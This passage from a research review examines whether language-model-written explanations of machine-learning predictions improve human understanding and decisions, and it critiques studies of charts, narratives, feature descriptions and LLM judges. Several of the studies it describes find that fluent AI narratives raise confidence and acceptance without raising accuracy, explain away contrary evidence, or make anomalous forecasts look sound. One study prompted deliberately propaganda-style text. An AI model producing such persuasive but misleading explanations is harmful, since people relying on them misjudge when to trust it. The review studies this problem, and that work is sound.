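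With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information. A two-and-six split yields 0.81 bits, and a one-and-seven split yields 0.54. The researchers scored each choice by the number of bits it yielded, then rescaled the scores so that the best available test always scored 1.

A program that learns rules from examples had produced this strategy as Prolog code. Two small language models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder V2 15B, put the code into plain English. A larger one, either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then turned their output into an explanation for people with no technical background. Three LLMs scored the results, and the researchers picked the final texts from the top quarter after checking them for errors.

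They recruited 150 people online and excluded six who took too long. Everyone practiced on circuits with feedback:

| Group | People | Help beyond practice and ordinary feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught | 40 | None |
| Language-model text | 62 | The chosen explanations, and highlights in the feedback |
| Expert text | 42 | Short explanations by experts, and the same kind of highlights |

The participants then chose tests for 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a clog in a system of water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all of them.

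The researchers had set their criterion in advance. "Ultra strong" machine learning, a term from the 1980s, means that a system's explanations must measurably improve people's own performance compared with learning alone. With $\tau_{ex}$ for the average score of people who received explanations and $\tau_h$ for the average of those who taught themselves, the effect is

$$E_{ex}=\tau_{ex}-\tau_h$$

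and it has to be reliably above zero. It was not. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = .32), pipes (p = .85) or lists (p = .41). This is why Ai and colleagues conclude that such explanations "do not yet suffice" to teach the strategy.

The expert text failed this test as well. It had an advantage only in analyses that the team calls exploratory. Among the 56 people who did well on their first problem, those who read the expert text chose better circuit tests than those who taught themselves (p = .046) or read the language model's text (p = .038). Both differences were large, about one standard deviation. The language-model group did no better than the self-taught group (p = .75).

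The expert advantage is open to doubt, partly because the 56 participants were split into three groups, averaging fewer than 20 people each. The advantage on lists appeared only among good starters who also read for a long time. On pipes, it appeared only on difficult problems among good starters who read quickly, and the difference from the self-taught group narrowly missed significance. When researchers divide the data in several such ways, some divisions will show a difference by chance.

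The texts suggest why the language model's version might not have helped. For choosing the best test, the expert text has 38 words and ends with the rule to "choose the test, for which the smaller group is largest". The language model's text has more than 300 words. It introduces a "Test Point Evaluator", a "Circuit Divider", a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", then explains how to use each. It gives the rule in brackets. The prompt was partly responsible, since it instructed the model to invent a name for each relevant part of the program. Although the words in "Group Size Calculator" are familiar, readers have to learn the phrase as a new name for counting.

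Ai and colleagues attribute the result mainly to this kind of complexity. In their earlier studies, explanations did harm when following them took more effort than solving the problem.

One of the chosen texts, meant to teach people how a test divides the gates into two groups, also seems to be wrong. Suppose gates 1 and 2 both feed gate 3, which feeds the lightbulb, and each part needs power from all its inputs. A participant adds power to the cable between gate 1 and gate 3. If the bulb comes on, gate 1 must be faulty, and if it stays off, the fault is in gate 2 or gate 3. The correct groups are therefore gate 1 alone and gates 2 and 3 together.

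The expert text gives this answer because it groups gates by whether all their outgoing cables lead to the test point. The language model's text groups gates by whether the test point is their only source of power. None of the three gates fits, since gate 3 also needs gate 2, so the model's text puts them all in one group. Its rule works for a simple line of gates but not for many branching circuits. The relation was named `exclusively_powers` in the code, and the language model apparently read it backwards, as what the test point powers instead of what powers the test point.

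The researchers had selected this text as correct. Feedback during practice may have made up for the error, but the experiment can't show whether the text failed because it was long, partly wrong, or both. The language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes. If the prompt encouraged long answers, though, it could still write 300 words where 38 would do.

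The LLM judges didn't detect these problems reliably. They scored the language models' explanations higher than handwritten templates that people had learned from in two of the team's earlier studies. They gave 8, 6 and 9 out of 10 to an explanation that the researchers rejected as technically incorrect. Their instructions listed depth, creativity and level of detail among the qualities to reward, which favors long texts. For the circuits, the judges received the short expert texts as reference answers, so the study doesn't directly compare the judges' scores for those texts with what people learned from them.

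### What wording can and cannot repair

A reader can fail to understand a described feature for different reasons, and better wording removes only some of them:

| What the reader lacks | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the words | The largest value of a running count of assignments | "The number of assignments submitted so far" |
| A sense of scale | A credit score of 56.95 | The average, or the share of people with a lower score |
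| A familiar quantity | The sum of the dates on which a student clicked | Worked examples and practice, or a different feature |
| A reason for the link with the outcome | The word "fit" as a sign of a bad review | Data and examples that show the link |

Plain wording can make a complicated formula fully understandable when the formula equals something people already know. For example, teachers would already use the phrases "the number of assignments submitted" and "the rank of the lowest score". The sum of dates has no familiar equivalent, so an accurate description of it still sounds strange. Calling it "how active the student was" would be easy to understand but wrong.

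It is often easy to give readers a sense of scale, but doing so requires data as well as the formula. In a later study of 43 features, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) found that people gave fairly low ratings to "hearing (right)", a measurement of the right ear. The words are simple, and the team suspects that the units were the problem. A prompt that contains only names and formulas, like the one for the wine features, doesn't give a language model enough information to explain whether a value is unusual.

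When people have trouble understanding what a feature measures, developers can choose another feature. Rossberg and colleagues tried this with data on phone and internet customers and on smokers. About 30 people rated each feature on the team's questionnaire. One model used the five most informative features. For the other, the team started with the eight or nine most informative and kept the five with the best ratings. In the smoking data, this replaced a liver enzyme and a kidney measure with age and weight. Accuracy, averaged over the two outcomes, was almost the same for both models (75.4% and 75.5%).

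The comparison does not measure how much performance is lost by using only five features. A similar model of the smoking data had reached 83.1% with all 24 features. Choosing clearer features barely reduced performance, but limiting the explanation to five features may have reduced it by more than seven points.

The team then assembled short explanations from both models using fixed rules, without a language model. In one test, 60 people chose which of two explanations they understood better. They had an estimated 64.5% chance of preferring the one with clearer features for the customer data and 71.5% for the smoking data. In the other test, 59 people rated single explanations on a scale from 10 to 50, and the differences were 1.03 and 0.08 points, neither significant. A direct choice is more sensitive because people use rating scales differently. Both tests measured perceived understanding,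 and the team recommends testing actual comprehension next.

People can also understand a feature and still be puzzled by its effect. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied models that predict from single words whether an Amazon review is positive. In reviews of car products, "fit" predicts a negative review, because people write about fit when a product doesn't fit and rarely mention it when it does. No rewording of "the review contains the word 'fit'" would explain why it predicts a negative review.

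Qu and colleagues gave 300 people different combinations of three aids for understanding a word's link to positive or negative reviews: a pie chart showing the share of reviews with the word that were positive, sample reviews, and common phrases containing the word. With the chart alone, people could tell whether the word was linked to positive or negative reviews, but they did not find the chart understandable, helpful or trustworthy. They did best with the chart plus either sample reviews or phrases, which helped them explain the link.

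A language model could explain the link without any of these aids, and its explanation for "fit" might well be right, but readers would have no sample reviews to check it against. The researchers also cite an experiment in which other researchers highlighted random words as signs of a review's sentiment, and participants made up reasons why those words mattered.

### The comparison that nobody has made

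No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see the raw name, a template description, a language model's description or an expert's description of the same engineered features, so how much language models improve on the alternatives is unknown. Tang and Bosch compared different features, all translated into plain English. Ai and colleagues compared two kinds of text about the same rules, but nobody in their experiment saw the code or a template, and the groups given text also saw highlights that the self-taught group did not.

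*Semantic Regexes* (2025) has the closest study design, though it tests learned features rather than engineered ones. In its user study of 12 GPT-2 features, each participant saw three features described in ordinary English and three others described in a structured pattern language, and had to write phrases to match each description. The researchers used only features with accurate descriptions in both formats, so that inaccurate descriptions would not distort the comparison. Asking people to write phrases is a better test than asking for ratings, because anyone can run a phrase through the model and see whether the feature responds.

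An experiment on engineered features could use questions that are just as easy to check. For the feature based on the lowest percentile, researchers could ask readers which of two students has the higher value, one with test scores of 80, 75 and 40 or one with 60, 60 and 60. The second student does, because a lowest score of 60 ranks above one of 40. A reader who thinks the feature is about average performance will pick the first student, whose average is 65. Someone who has read that the feature depends on clicks will ask for information that the formula doesn't use. Rating how clear the description seemed would not reveal either mistake.

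## Whether written explanations help people understand a model

Several teams have compared text about a model's predictions with charts of the same information. Comparing a chart with and without text shows what the text adds, while comparing text with a chart shows which works better alone. Comparing text with no explanation is an easier test for the text to pass. If every reader gets the text, the results can't show what it contributed, however well the readers do.

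### Ratings of charts with and without text

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, added text to charts and measured perceived understanding. They used seven published charts on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. GPT-5.6 Sol received an image of each chart with background on the model being explained and its task. It then wrote a short text that stated the model's purpose and the chart type, explained how to read the chart and what it showed in this case, and gave an analogy and the practical use.

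In August 2026, 128 people recruited online went through all seven charts twice, once with the text and once without, in random order. After each chart, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and with a statement that they trusted the prediction. With the text, ratings of understanding were 0.35 points higher (3.96, up from 3.61) and ratings of trust were 0.26 points higher (4.01, up from about 3.76; p < .001 for both). Ratings of understanding were higher for every chart. The smallest gain, 0.19, was for a biography with highlighted words, which people already found easy, and the largest, 0.53, was for a heatmap of a circuit board.

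People who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained the most. They also started with lower ratings, which left them more room to go up than people who already answered 4 or 5. The measure of experience may also be unreliable, because 59% of this general online sample reported using such tools at least weekly, and some of them may have been thinking of ordinary chatbots.

The text also included favorable results that the chart did not. For the circuit board, it said that heatmaps had raised human inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. The prompt included an instruction to mention such improvements where available. A reader could reasonably trust the prediction more after learning this, without understanding the heatmap any better. The text also said that the heatmap shows where the model found something unusual, but not why. A reader who understood this might well have given a lower rating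 to "I understand how the model works".

Truss and colleagues estimated how closely the gains in understanding and trust were linked. The text raised rated understanding by 0.351 points, and each extra point went with 0.682 more points of trust. Multiplying these gives 0.239, nearly all of the total trust gain of 0.255. But the same people gave both ratings for each chart, so a good impression of the text could have raised both. The team acknowledges that a logical-sounding text could create an "illusion" of understanding, and nobody in the study had to answer a question about what a chart meant.

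The result seems repeatable. The 75 of 128 people who passed all the attention checks gained about as much as the full group. In an earlier round with 63 other people and text from GPT-4o, understanding rose by 0.43 points and trust by 0.30. The newer language model didn't produce larger gains, although the two samples may have differed in other ways.

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, separated the effect of adding any text from the effect of adding text that fits the reader. Their software sends SHAP values and charts to a GPT model, and the developer can add clearer feature names, definitions and background, and specify a language and level of expertise. The prompt also defines the symbols in the chart, because ChatGPT had sometimes confused the prediction for a patient with the average prediction.

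Five laypeople and two doctors rated explanations of a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. The table gives their average agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements about how understandable each version was:

| Version | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart and generic text | 2.64 | 3.9 |
| Chart and text with added context | 3.28 | 4.2 |

The laypeople gained from having text and from the added context. The doctors gained less from the text and very little from the context, which raised their average rating from 3.9 to 4.2, a total of three points across ten ratings. The doctors said they preferred short, focused explanations.

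Seven participants are enough to suggest explanations for this pattern but too few to test them. The chart used abbreviations such as AST and ALT, which doctors know but most laypeople don't. The text explained that these are liver enzymes and that high levels can indicate damage. Much of the laypeople's gain may therefore have come from learning what the medical terms meant, which they could also have learned from a glossary.

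### Questions with right answers

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, asked comprehension questions rather than relying on ratings alone. They had GPT-4 write two kinds of "XAIstories". For the kind based on SHAP values, the prompt describes the dataset, explains how SHAP works, and gives the prediction, whether it was correct, and a table of every feature's value and SHAP value. GPT-4 has to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that uses only the most important features and ends with a summary.

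The other kind starts from a counterfactual, a change to the input that would change the prediction. For a photograph, software divides the picture into labeled parts, blurs them one at a time and checks whether the classifier changes its answer. One classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, but not when the cloud in the photograph was blurred. Given this result and a description of the photograph, GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The blurring shows that the cloud affected the prediction, but the resemblance to a missile trail is GPT-4's guess about why.

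The comprehension test covered only the SHAP stories. Sixty-eight people without a data science background answered four questions about loan applicants, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart, so here the text replaced the chart:

| Question | Correct with story | Correct with chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best explains the assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features probably affect the decision? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
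| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (counted as "correct" if it matched the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The last question measures agreement with the model, which is a matter for research on decisions.

The 50-point gain on the first question is less impressive than it looks, because the prompt required every story to end with a summary. Readers of the stories could find the answer by matching one summary to another, while readers of the chart had to write their own. A summary is still useful to a bank customer who wants to know the main reasons. The second question is a better test of understanding because readers had to work out something new. On that question, the stories helped 11 more people out of 68 answer correctly.

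Each question also appeared only once with each format, and the two versions concerned different applicants. If the applicant in the chart version was a harder case, the chart would look worse than it is. Repeating each question with several applicants, and swapping which ones came with a story, would have separated the effect of the format from the effect of the applicant.

Martens and colleagues surveyed laypeople and data scientists separately on whether they found the stories convincing. The 66 laypeople, who saw the features but no SHAP chart or alternative text, said yes in 93.2% of cases. Among the 36 data scientists, who saw the chart and the SHAP values, the figure was 77.8%. Five of the data scientists objected that the stories made assumptions that might not be correct, and one described a story as "postulating beyond the facts".

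The results of the image survey are a reason to treat such ratings separately from accuracy. People wrote their own explanation of a classifier's mistake and then compared it with GPT-4's. They found GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time when it was based on a counterfactual, and 66.8% of the time when GPT-4 had no counterfactual and could only guess why the classifier was wrong.

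A fluent story can also get simple facts wrong. In the loan example the team prints, the story places the applicant in "their own house", but the table above it lists the applicant's housing as rented. The table also lists real estate under property, which may have caused the error.

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system, built before ChatGPT appeared, that replaces charts with a conversation. A user can ask how important body mass index is for patients over 30, then ask which features matter more "for these people". A small language model translates each question into a command, such as selecting the patients over 30 and ranking the features. Ordinary software runs the command and puts the results into a template. Because the language model writes none of the answer,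 it can't invent facts, but it can still misinterpret the question.

The comparison was with a popular dashboard of menus and charts for the same diabetes model. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with each tool. On the questions they completed, 45 health workers were right 91.8% of the time with TalkToModel and 66.1% with the dashboard. Thirteen machine learning professionals scored 100% and 62.5%. Many people gave up on questions when using the dashboard, so counting those as wrong makes the gap wider:

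| Group | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers | 49% | 79% |
| Machine learning professionals | 46% | 94% |

The questions used to compare TalkToModel with a dashboard tested whether people could find information. One asked whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, which TalkToModel can answer directly. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required opening the right tab, choosing the right patient and ranking the features. The result is good evidence that asking is easier than searching through menus, but weaker evidence that people understood the model's behavior better afterward, since nobody had to answer questions without the tool.

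*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool for explaining what happens inside a language model. ELIA's interactive charts show which words influenced an answer, which kind of task the prompt resembles and which learned features were active as the model produced it. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, writes an explanation beside each chart.

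Eighteen computer science undergraduates used the system's three main pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each. Novices averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and the most experienced 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not significant (p = .23), which Eidt and Feldhus take as a sign that the system reduced barriers for beginners.

The scores are too high to support that conclusion. Novices missed less than half a question out of nine on average, so the small gap could just as well be due to easy questions. With 18 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for experienced users. Every student had the written explanations, so we can't tell how they would have done with the charts alone. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context,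 which would have helped novices in particular.

### Writing text that activates a feature

The *Semantic Regexes* study compared descriptions of learned features in ordinary English with descriptions in a structured language by having people write phrases to match them. The structured language has three main building blocks. A `symbol` matches an exact string, a `lexeme` matches any form of a word, and a `field` matches anything in a category. They can be combined, so `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a feature that activates on a politician's name after a title.

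GPT-4o-mini wrote structured and English descriptions of features from GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and then scored them. The structured descriptions were about as accurate as the English ones, although statistical tests confirmed this for only some of the measures and models. They were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two ways of writing English descriptions. When GPT-4o-mini described the same feature from different samples of text, it produced identical structured descriptions 33.6% of the time, versus 12.2% and 0% for the two kinds of English description.

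The 24 participants in the user study were AI experts. For each description they wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. With $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ for the activations on the first three phrases and $a_0$ for the near miss, the score was

$$\max(a_1,a_2,a_3)-a_0$$

Activations of 8, 5 and 2, with 1 for the near miss, would give a score of 7. Readers of the structured descriptions did as well or better on 9 of the 12 features. Three features show how the wording affected what people wrote:

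| The feature activates on | Structured description | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of "expected to" | `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` | The English version added that the phrase indicates anticipation. One reader wrongly concluded that a sentence about the phrase itself would not count. |
| Times followed by "p.m." | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | Everyone who read this version included "p.m." One reader of the English version wrote about an evening time without it. |
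| Days of the week in full sentences | `[:field days of the week:]` | Many people wrote only "Monday" or another single word, which barely activated the feature. The English version led to longer phrases that worked better. |

Both formats can therefore mislead, since English can add irrelevant details and the structured language can omit important ones. The study compared two kinds of text, so it doesn't show how either compares with a list of the passages that activate the feature. It was also small, and all its participants were experts. The results for individual features are useful examples, but nine out of twelve is not strong evidence for a general advantage.

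### Predicting answers to changed questions

Readers can answer most comprehension questions by looking in the text. In a stricter test, called counterfactual simulatability, researchers change the input and ask readers to predict the model's new output. To do this, readers need some idea of the rule behind the first prediction, and a correct sentence about that prediction may not give them that.

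The explanation for the student with a 76% chance of passing listed −7 points for few clicks. The model's average prediction for all students with that student's test scores, whatever their clicks, is 80%. A reader asked to estimate that average might naturally add the 7 points back and answer 83%. The explanation was accurate, but it didn't contain enough information to answer this question.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used the test on explanations that language models give for their own answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a changed version of the question. They predicted how GPT-4 would answer the changed version, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. The comparison is therefore between text and no explanation. The measure of usefulness is

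$$\Delta=\text{accuracy with the explanation}-\text{accuracy without it}$$

The researchers changed 50 questions in seven ways:

| Type of change | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A related word, such as "sports car" for "car" | 76% | 80% |
| A different quantity, such as "some birds" for "all birds" | 82% | 84% |
| An added fact, such as that the animal is a wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
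| A reversed assumption, such as a president in place of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Free rewriting by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Free rewriting by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Free rewriting by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations improve people's predictions, but a gain this small could easily be due to chance. Because the explanation always came second, people may also have improved slightly just by thinking about the question again.

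The participants' written reasons suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned a program that provides free school lunches to eligible students, and a participant could apply this directly to a new question about who is guaranteed lunch. Another explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would also judge police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. Explanations also helped little when the new question changed a condition they hadn't covered.

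GPT-4's explanations of its own answers may not describe how it reached them, so this result doesn't apply directly to text based on SHAP values. Each question also had only two possible answers, and for some types of change people could do well by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. Where that worked, as with "some birds", an explanation could not help much. The test would suit narrative explanations of predictions about students or loans, where researchers can change any feature and run the model again.

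### Language models as stand-in readers

Human participants are expensive, so researchers often have a language model make the predictions instead, but a large gain in the model's accuracy is poor evidence that explanations would help people. In the same study, explanations raised a weaker LLM judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average, a stronger judge's by about 15, and people's by 2. On the questions that people answered, an LLM judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

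Explanations may not help stronger judges. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of two Qwen models' unusual behavior and mistakes, with five LLM judges ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help the judges predict what would change the behavior. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weak judges but made the strong ones worse at predicting, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

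One reason for such results is that a judge can do the original task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the output of text classifiers. They chose the test cases so that the classifier was right on half of them, so a judge that always gave the true answer would match it 50% of the time. On several datasets, a judge that saw only the task and the category names, with no explanation or examples of the classifier's behavior, matched it more than 70% of the time. Even if this judge matched every correct output, it must also have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7.

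Adding explanations made only a small difference for three of the four judges and did not help the fourth. The quality of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For a classifier that sorts biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one explanation linked "dentist" to words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as signs against "dentist". The judge's average score was 0.712 with both.

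Hiding the category names should force the judge to use the explanation, but it creates another shortcut. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", an explanation can score well just by revealing that Class 0 means surgeon. Poché and colleagues built explanations that did only this, and these beat every real method they tested. They recommend including this kind of baseline and using more cases where the classifier is wrong, because such cases show whether the judge has learned anything about that particular classifier.

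### Whether people know how well they understand

Ratings are a useful substitute for these tests only if people who feel they understand also do better. The two agreed in the comprehension study of SHAP stories, where 79.4% of people felt more confident with the stories and the group answered more questions correctly. But Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident and barely improved. Only about half of the machine learning professionals who used TalkToModel would choose it over the dashboard, even though they answered every question they completed with it correctly.

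Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people rate useful explanations higher than empty ones. Some participants received "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no useful information, and others received explanations they could act on. The useful explanations led to significantly better results on objective tests of understanding, but people rated both kinds as equally satisfying. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) also reports better performance with useful explanations and no significant difference in ratings, which were slightly higher when participants received no explanation.

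These findings affect how to interpret the studies of charts with added text. The gain of 0.35 points in perceived understanding could mean that the text taught people something, but an empty text might produce a similar gain. Adding a third version to that experiment, with text of the same length that describes the chart without interpreting it, would help distinguish these possibilities, as would asking participants a few questions about what each chart shows.

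How informative a person's rating is may also depend on the explanation's accuracy. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with highlighted charts instead of prose. They invented a classifier that sorted time series into two classes, so they knew exactly which part of each series it used. They randomly assigned 200 people to see highlights that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Everyone practiced on 20 examples with feedback, then predicted the classifier's answers for another 20 without feedback.

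People predicted less accurately with highlights that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants did well. Participants' ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only in the group with fully correct highlights. If the same is true of prose, readers' sense of having understood a text is least reliable when the text contains errors, which is when they most need to know if they have misunderstood.

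Correct predictions are also limited evidence of understanding. Some people who accurately predicted the classifier's answers described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what it had used. They could have noticed a different pattern that happened to occur alongside the real one in these 40 examples. Their predictions would be reliable only while the two patterns occurred together, so a good test needs some inputs changed to include one without the other.

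## Whether written explanations improve decisions

To test whether understanding a prediction better helps people decide when to follow it, researchers show people cases with known outcomes, give them a model's prediction for each, and compare their decisions with and without a written explanation. In several of these experiments, people accepted more predictions when they had an explanation but didn't make more correct decisions.

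### The arithmetic of reliance

Suppose a teacher sees predictions about whether 100 students will pass, and 75 of the predictions are right. With only two possible outcomes, the teacher makes a correct decision by accepting a right prediction or rejecting a wrong one. Here is one way that text could change the teacher's decisions:

| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted, of 75 | 60 | 65 |
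| Wrong predictions accepted, of 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong predictions rejected, of 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 75 | 75 |

With the text, the teacher accepts ten more predictions, but five of them are right and five are wrong, so the number of correct decisions stays at 75. If $p$ is the share of predictions that are right, and the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions rise by $\Delta_R$ and $\Delta_W$, accuracy changes by

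$$p\,\Delta_R-(1-p)\,\Delta_W$$

In the table, the acceptance rate rises by 6.7 points for right predictions and by 20 points for wrong ones. Because there are three times as many right predictions, the teacher accepts five more of each, and the number of correct decisions stays the same. If both rates had risen by 8 points, the teacher would have accepted six more right predictions and two more wrong ones, for a net gain of four correct decisions.

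Even indiscriminate trust can therefore help if the model is accurate enough. A teacher who accepted every prediction would be right 75 times. That would help a teacher who gets only 65 right by rejecting too many predictions, but hurt one who gets 85 right by using information about the students that the model lacks. Text that leads people to accept predictions they would have rejected improves their accuracy only if more than half of those predictions are right.

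The two kinds of error can also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose all 100 predictions are that the student will pass, and the teacher offers tutoring whenever they reject a prediction. With the text, five fewer students get tutoring they don't need, and five more miss tutoring they do need. Accuracy is the same, but most teachers would probably consider this a worse result.

### Neutral and persuasive narratives

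Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people recruited online. Half judged whether high-school students had passed a class, and half judged whether US adults earned more than $108,000 a year. For each case, they saw a table of personal details and a prediction from GPT-4o. A quarter saw only the table and prediction, while the others also saw a narrative that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. For the extremely persuasive narratives, the researchers requested "a propaganda and logical fallacies style" in the prompt.

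GPT-4o made these predictions itself from the personal details, so the narratives were not based on SHAP values. Nobody can check whether the narratives gave GPT-4o's actual reasons. They also tended to explain away evidence against the prediction. For example, GPT-4o predicted a high income for a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week. The neutral narrative noted that executives often receive bonuses, the persuasive one suggested she had a high hourly wage, and the extreme one called her short week "a strategic choice".

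Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = .44), but acceptance of the predictions did (p = .03). People accepted more predictions with the neutral narrative than with no narrative (p = .03). The increase with the persuasive narrative was not quite significant, and acceptance tapered off with the extreme one. Marusich and colleagues had expected more persuasive text to raise acceptance and lower accuracy, but neither happened. The article shows the groups' averages only in a plot. The effects were small. After allowing for the difference between the two datasets, the type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in acceptance and less than 1% in accuracy.

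In an exploratory analysis, the narratives raised acceptance of wrong predictions at least as much as acceptance of right ones. GPT-4o was right in roughly 70% of cases, so if both rates had risen by 5 points, people would have made only two more correct decisions per 100. The experiment could easily have missed an increase or decrease of that size.

In an exploratory analysis, people took longest to decide after reading the extreme narratives, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared. In another, 30% of people were more accurate than GPT-4o with the prediction alone, 31% with neutral text, 23% with persuasive text and 24% with extreme text, but these shares don't differ significantly.

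After every decision, participants learned whether they had been right, which would have helped them judge how far to trust GPT-4o. A teacher or loan officer may wait months to find out, so over-reliance could be worse in practice. The team also generated narratives with the newer GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found similar differences among the three styles, but did not test the new narratives on people.

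Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?*, found much the same with pictures. People identified dog breeds with the help of an image classifier. They saw heatmaps of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the classifier's prediction, either alone or with a narrative written by GPT-4o. The narratives made people more confident, especially when the classifier was right, but not more accurate overall. People also accepted more wrong predictions when they had a narrative.

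### Narratives written from SHAP values

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested narratives that did use SHAP values, but the readers were LLM judges, not people. The prediction model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about 60 forecasts. The same two models then acted as the readers, with prompts describing them as having a limited background in machine learning and statistics.

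The judges made 2,730 judgments in five tasks. In the comparisons below, they always had the SHAP values, so the narrative only put into words the data they already had:

| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how far off the forecast is, in four bands | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, run again with an extra control | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict whether the forecast rises, falls or stays similar when three features change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
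| Estimate the error after studying five examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: normal inputs | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Judge whether a forecast is reliable: unusual inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove that the narratives had no effect. For the first task, Lukassen and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 1.48. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a ratio below 1 means that the judges did worse with the narrative. If judges would get a forecast right 42% of the time without the narrative, the interval corresponds to about 25% to 51% with it. The interval for the fourth task, 0.75 to 4.61, is compatible with a large benefit.

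Error estimation was also a poor test of whether the text helped. The error was between 5% and 15%, the second band, for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so a judge who always chose that band would have been right 48% of the time. The real judges were right less often than that in every version of the first two tasks. SHAP values show why a model made a forecast but reveal little about how far off it will be, and a narrative that accurately describes them can't add that information.

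The second task included a control for the effect of having any text. Some judgments came with no narrative, some with the correct one, and some with a narrative written for a different week. The swapped narratives resemble the "placebic" explanations that Shymanski and colleagues tested on people. Each is as long and fluent as the correct one, but its details belong to another forecast. If only the correct text has an effect, its content is probably the cause, but if both have the same effect, the presence of a fluent text is probably enough to produce it.

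Accuracy with the swapped text was 45.8%, not significantly different from the other two conditions. Average confidence, on a five-point scale, was 3.81 with no narrative, 3.95 with the correct one and 3.90 with the swapped one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rises with the mere presence of text. The averages fit that conclusion, but the rise with swapped text narrowly missed significance (p = .051). In the first task, adding the narrative did not significantly raise confidence (p = .62).

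A narrative swapped in from the wrong week could also still contain the most useful fact for this task, the model's usual error. The article's sample narrative includes this figure, about 20 kilowatt-hours, which is the same for every week.

The clearest result was for unusual inputs. The researchers replaced the previous weeks' figures with extreme ones, very low in winter and very high in summer, and reran the forecasting model. The narratives accurately described the new SHAP values, but judges flagged only 15% of these forecasts as unreliable when they had the narratives, significantly fewer than the 30% they flagged without them. Although the prompt had asked the writer to help the reader understand how much to trust the forecast, the narratives presented the strange figures as sensible reasons for it.

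People might have noticed that a house was using almost no electricity in January, or they might have trusted the text even more than the judges did. In Hong and Roth's study of predicted answers, an LLM judge agreed with people only about 60% of the time, which is a reason not to assume either outcome.

### Experiments with doctors

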